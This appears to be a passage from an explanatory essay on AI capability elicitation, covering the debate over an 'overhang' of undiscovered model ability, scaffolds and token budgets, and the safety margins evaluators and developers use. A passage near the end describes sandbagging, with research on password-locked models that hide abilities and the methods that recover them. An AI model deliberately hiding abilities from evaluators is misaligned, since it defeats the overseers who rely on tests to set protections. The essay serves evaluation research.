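Pimpale and colleagues also forecast when an agent would match human experts on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks. Their best guess was December 2026, but their 95% interval ran from August 2025 to May 2033. A scaffold worth two to four months makes little difference to a forecast that uncertain, but it matters more once a model is close to the expert score.

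### The dispute over an overhang

*We are likely in an AI overhang and this is bad*, a LessWrong post by a researcher who had studied open-source models at the AI company Conjecture, argues that companies leave a lot of ability undiscovered because they move on to the next model too quickly. People discovered most of GPT-3's abilities after its release, through better prompts and scaffolds. This overhang would be much smaller if a company got everything it could from one model before training another.

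The post's main concern is *red lines*, levels of ability at which developers or governments have agreed to stop or add protections. If a test shows that a model has just reached a red line, the model's true ability may already be well past that line. If governments paused the training of new models, existing ones could keep improving as people learned to use them better.

In the replies, written when GPT-5 was among the newest models, one commenter guesses that the overhang had stayed the same or shrunk since GPT-4, reasoning that reinforcement learning should bring out most of a model's ability on the kinds of task the training covers, at least with a similar amount of computation. The commenter thinks spending vastly more computation might get results 6 to 12 months early, but at an impractical cost. AISI's token-budget estimate points to a similar lead (11 months at the faster pace),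 although its runs cost only about $10 on average.

Another commenter argues that a better model improves results more than a better scaffold does. By this account, METR spent a lot of effort on its scaffolds and gained less than it would have by waiting six months for developers to improve their training. The commenter concludes that even the best scaffold from three years later probably wouldn't have changed METR's results drastically, and doubts that any scaffold could raise SWE-bench scores more than the move from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4 did.

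There is evidence on both sides. OpenAI's training improved GPT-4 about three times as much as METR's scaffolds did. But AISI found that new models in minimal scaffolds had historically not beaten the previous generation's best agent on SWE-bench. The Opus 4 figures suggest that by 2025 the commenter was closer to right about the kind of programming SWE-bench tests.

But even if a better model always adds more than elicitation does, elicitation can account for many of the first crossings. In effect, the reply is that g is smaller than r. If r = 10 and g = 4, the next model adds two and a half times as much as elicitation, yet elicitation still accounts for 40% of the first crossings. The reply is a good argument that elicitation won't replace new models, but a weaker one against expecting surprises between releases.

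The post's author also says that an hour learning to write better prompts still brings "massive returns". ReasonLab's results suggest otherwise for general phrases on self-contained questions, but the claim is more plausible for prompts that supply missing facts about a task. Another commenter asks for a concrete task that current models fail but better elicitation would solve. The author names only general methods, such as scaffolds and fine-tuning, and replies that nobody could have named today's techniques three years earlier either. That's a fair point about unknown techniques, but it would apply whether the overhang was large or small.

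One commenter suggests a better test, which is whether the best models from 6, 12 or 18 months ago could match today's with the best possible elicitation. In the record cases from 2025 and 2026, elicitation gave much shorter leads. Gemini 2.5 Pro in Huang and Yang's scaffold beat GPT-5's default result on olympiad problems, but GPT-5 came out only about two months after the June 2025 version of Gemini. On ARC-AGI-2, GPT-5.2 Pro matched Poetiq's score with Gemini 3 Pro within weeks. These cases support an overhang of weeks or months, not a year or more. They also come from heavily studied benchmarks, where a gap is least likely to go unnoticed.

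The overhang may be larger where nobody has put in that effort. One commenter estimates that people had spent at least ten times as many hours on Claude Code's scaffold as on the one for either VendingBench, where a model runs a simulated vending business, or AI Village, where agents use ordinary computer programs. In its own experiment with a model running a shop, Anthropic blamed many of the failures on missing tools and instructions. Other commenters reply that using a computer through its screen is harder for models than programming, so the extra mistakes don't show how much a better scaffold would help.

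Alex Zhang, who co-wrote the paper on recursive language models, argues more strongly for an overhang in his blog post *Language Models will be Scaffolds*. He thinks existing models are "severely underutilized" and expects more progress from new ways of using them. Results from his own scaffold support this on one of the long-list tasks he tried, but much less on the others.

### How evaluators allow for later gains

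Evaluators can't test a model before release with scaffolds that nobody has invented yet. The usual answer is a *safety margin*, which means acting before the measured ability reaches the level of concern. Suppose a developer decides that a model needs much stronger protections once it can complete 40-hour hacking tasks, and in testing it can complete 16-hour ones. A later scaffold that multiplies task length by 1.5 would raise this to 24 hours, still below the threshold.

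However, a margin can't make up for a poor test. If the evaluator allowed only 2.5 million tokens, and raising the budget to 50 million multiplies the length of tasks the model can complete by seven, the model could already complete 112-hour tasks on the day of the test. It makes more sense to raise the budget first and keep the margin for methods nobody has tried. AISI acknowledges that its results may generally underestimate the most that models can do.

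Choosing the size of the margin is harder. The gap between weak and strong elicitation on SWE-bench Verified was 29 points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and apparently about seven for Claude Opus 4. A 29-point margin would have been far too large for Opus 4 on programming, but a seven-point margin might have been too small for a neglected kind of task.

The commenter who thinks the overhang has shrunk suggests a rough limit on how well a model could do messier tasks that its training neglected. The evaluator assumes that better elicitation could make the model as good at these tasks as it is at ones its training covered, such as programming. If a model can complete 12-hour programming tasks but fails at one-hour business tasks, the evaluator would plan as if it could complete 12-hour business tasks. This will often overestimate the model's ability, which is safer than underestimating it. Another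 commenter objects that this isn't enough for strong assurance, because elicitation methods may gradually stop working on more advanced systems without anyone noticing.

A model might also hide an ability, which evaluators call *sandbagging* when it does so deliberately. In *The Elicitation Game*, researchers trained models to show certain abilities only when given a password, then tried to bring out those abilities without it. Fine-tuning worked best, solved examples and writing the start of the model's response worked fairly well, and directly altering the model's internal activity did not work. Prompts alone may therefore miss abilities that fine-tuning would find. Gains from fine-tuning don't count toward the elicitation gap, but they help check whether the prompts were good enough. Outside evaluators often can't fine-tune a company's private model, though anyone can fine-tune an open-weight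 one.

Evaluators can catch some of what a margin misses by rerunning an old model when a better scaffold appears. But leading models change about every seven weeks, so evaluators have to choose between retesting an old model and testing a new one. A retest also comes too late to withdraw a model if anyone could already download its weights. Developers of open-weight models therefore need a wider margin at release than companies that can still restrict access.

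Developers' own rules contain versions of both ideas. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 revision, quotes OpenAI as treating any one-time elicitation as a lower bound on a frontier model's capabilities. OpenAI planned to run automated tests often and more thorough investigations less often. The revised *Preparedness Framework* also set up research categories, including sandbagging, for possible dangers that OpenAI did not yet track formally, partly to develop better elicitation for them.

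The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* included an explicit margin, letting Anthropic keep its existing protections only if a model's abilities were "sufficiently far away" from the levels that required stronger ones. If Anthropic moved a model to stronger protections, it had to run a follow-up assessment to confirm that the model didn't need still more. Anthropic has since rewritten the policy. The version that took effect on 8 July 2026 includes a long section on regular accounts of risk, called Risk Reports, with rules on their timing and on review by outsiders.

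Outside reviewers can help most by trying scaffolds and token budgets that the developer didn't. To do that, they need access to the model as well as the developer's written account of it, and more time than the few days METR had with o1-preview.
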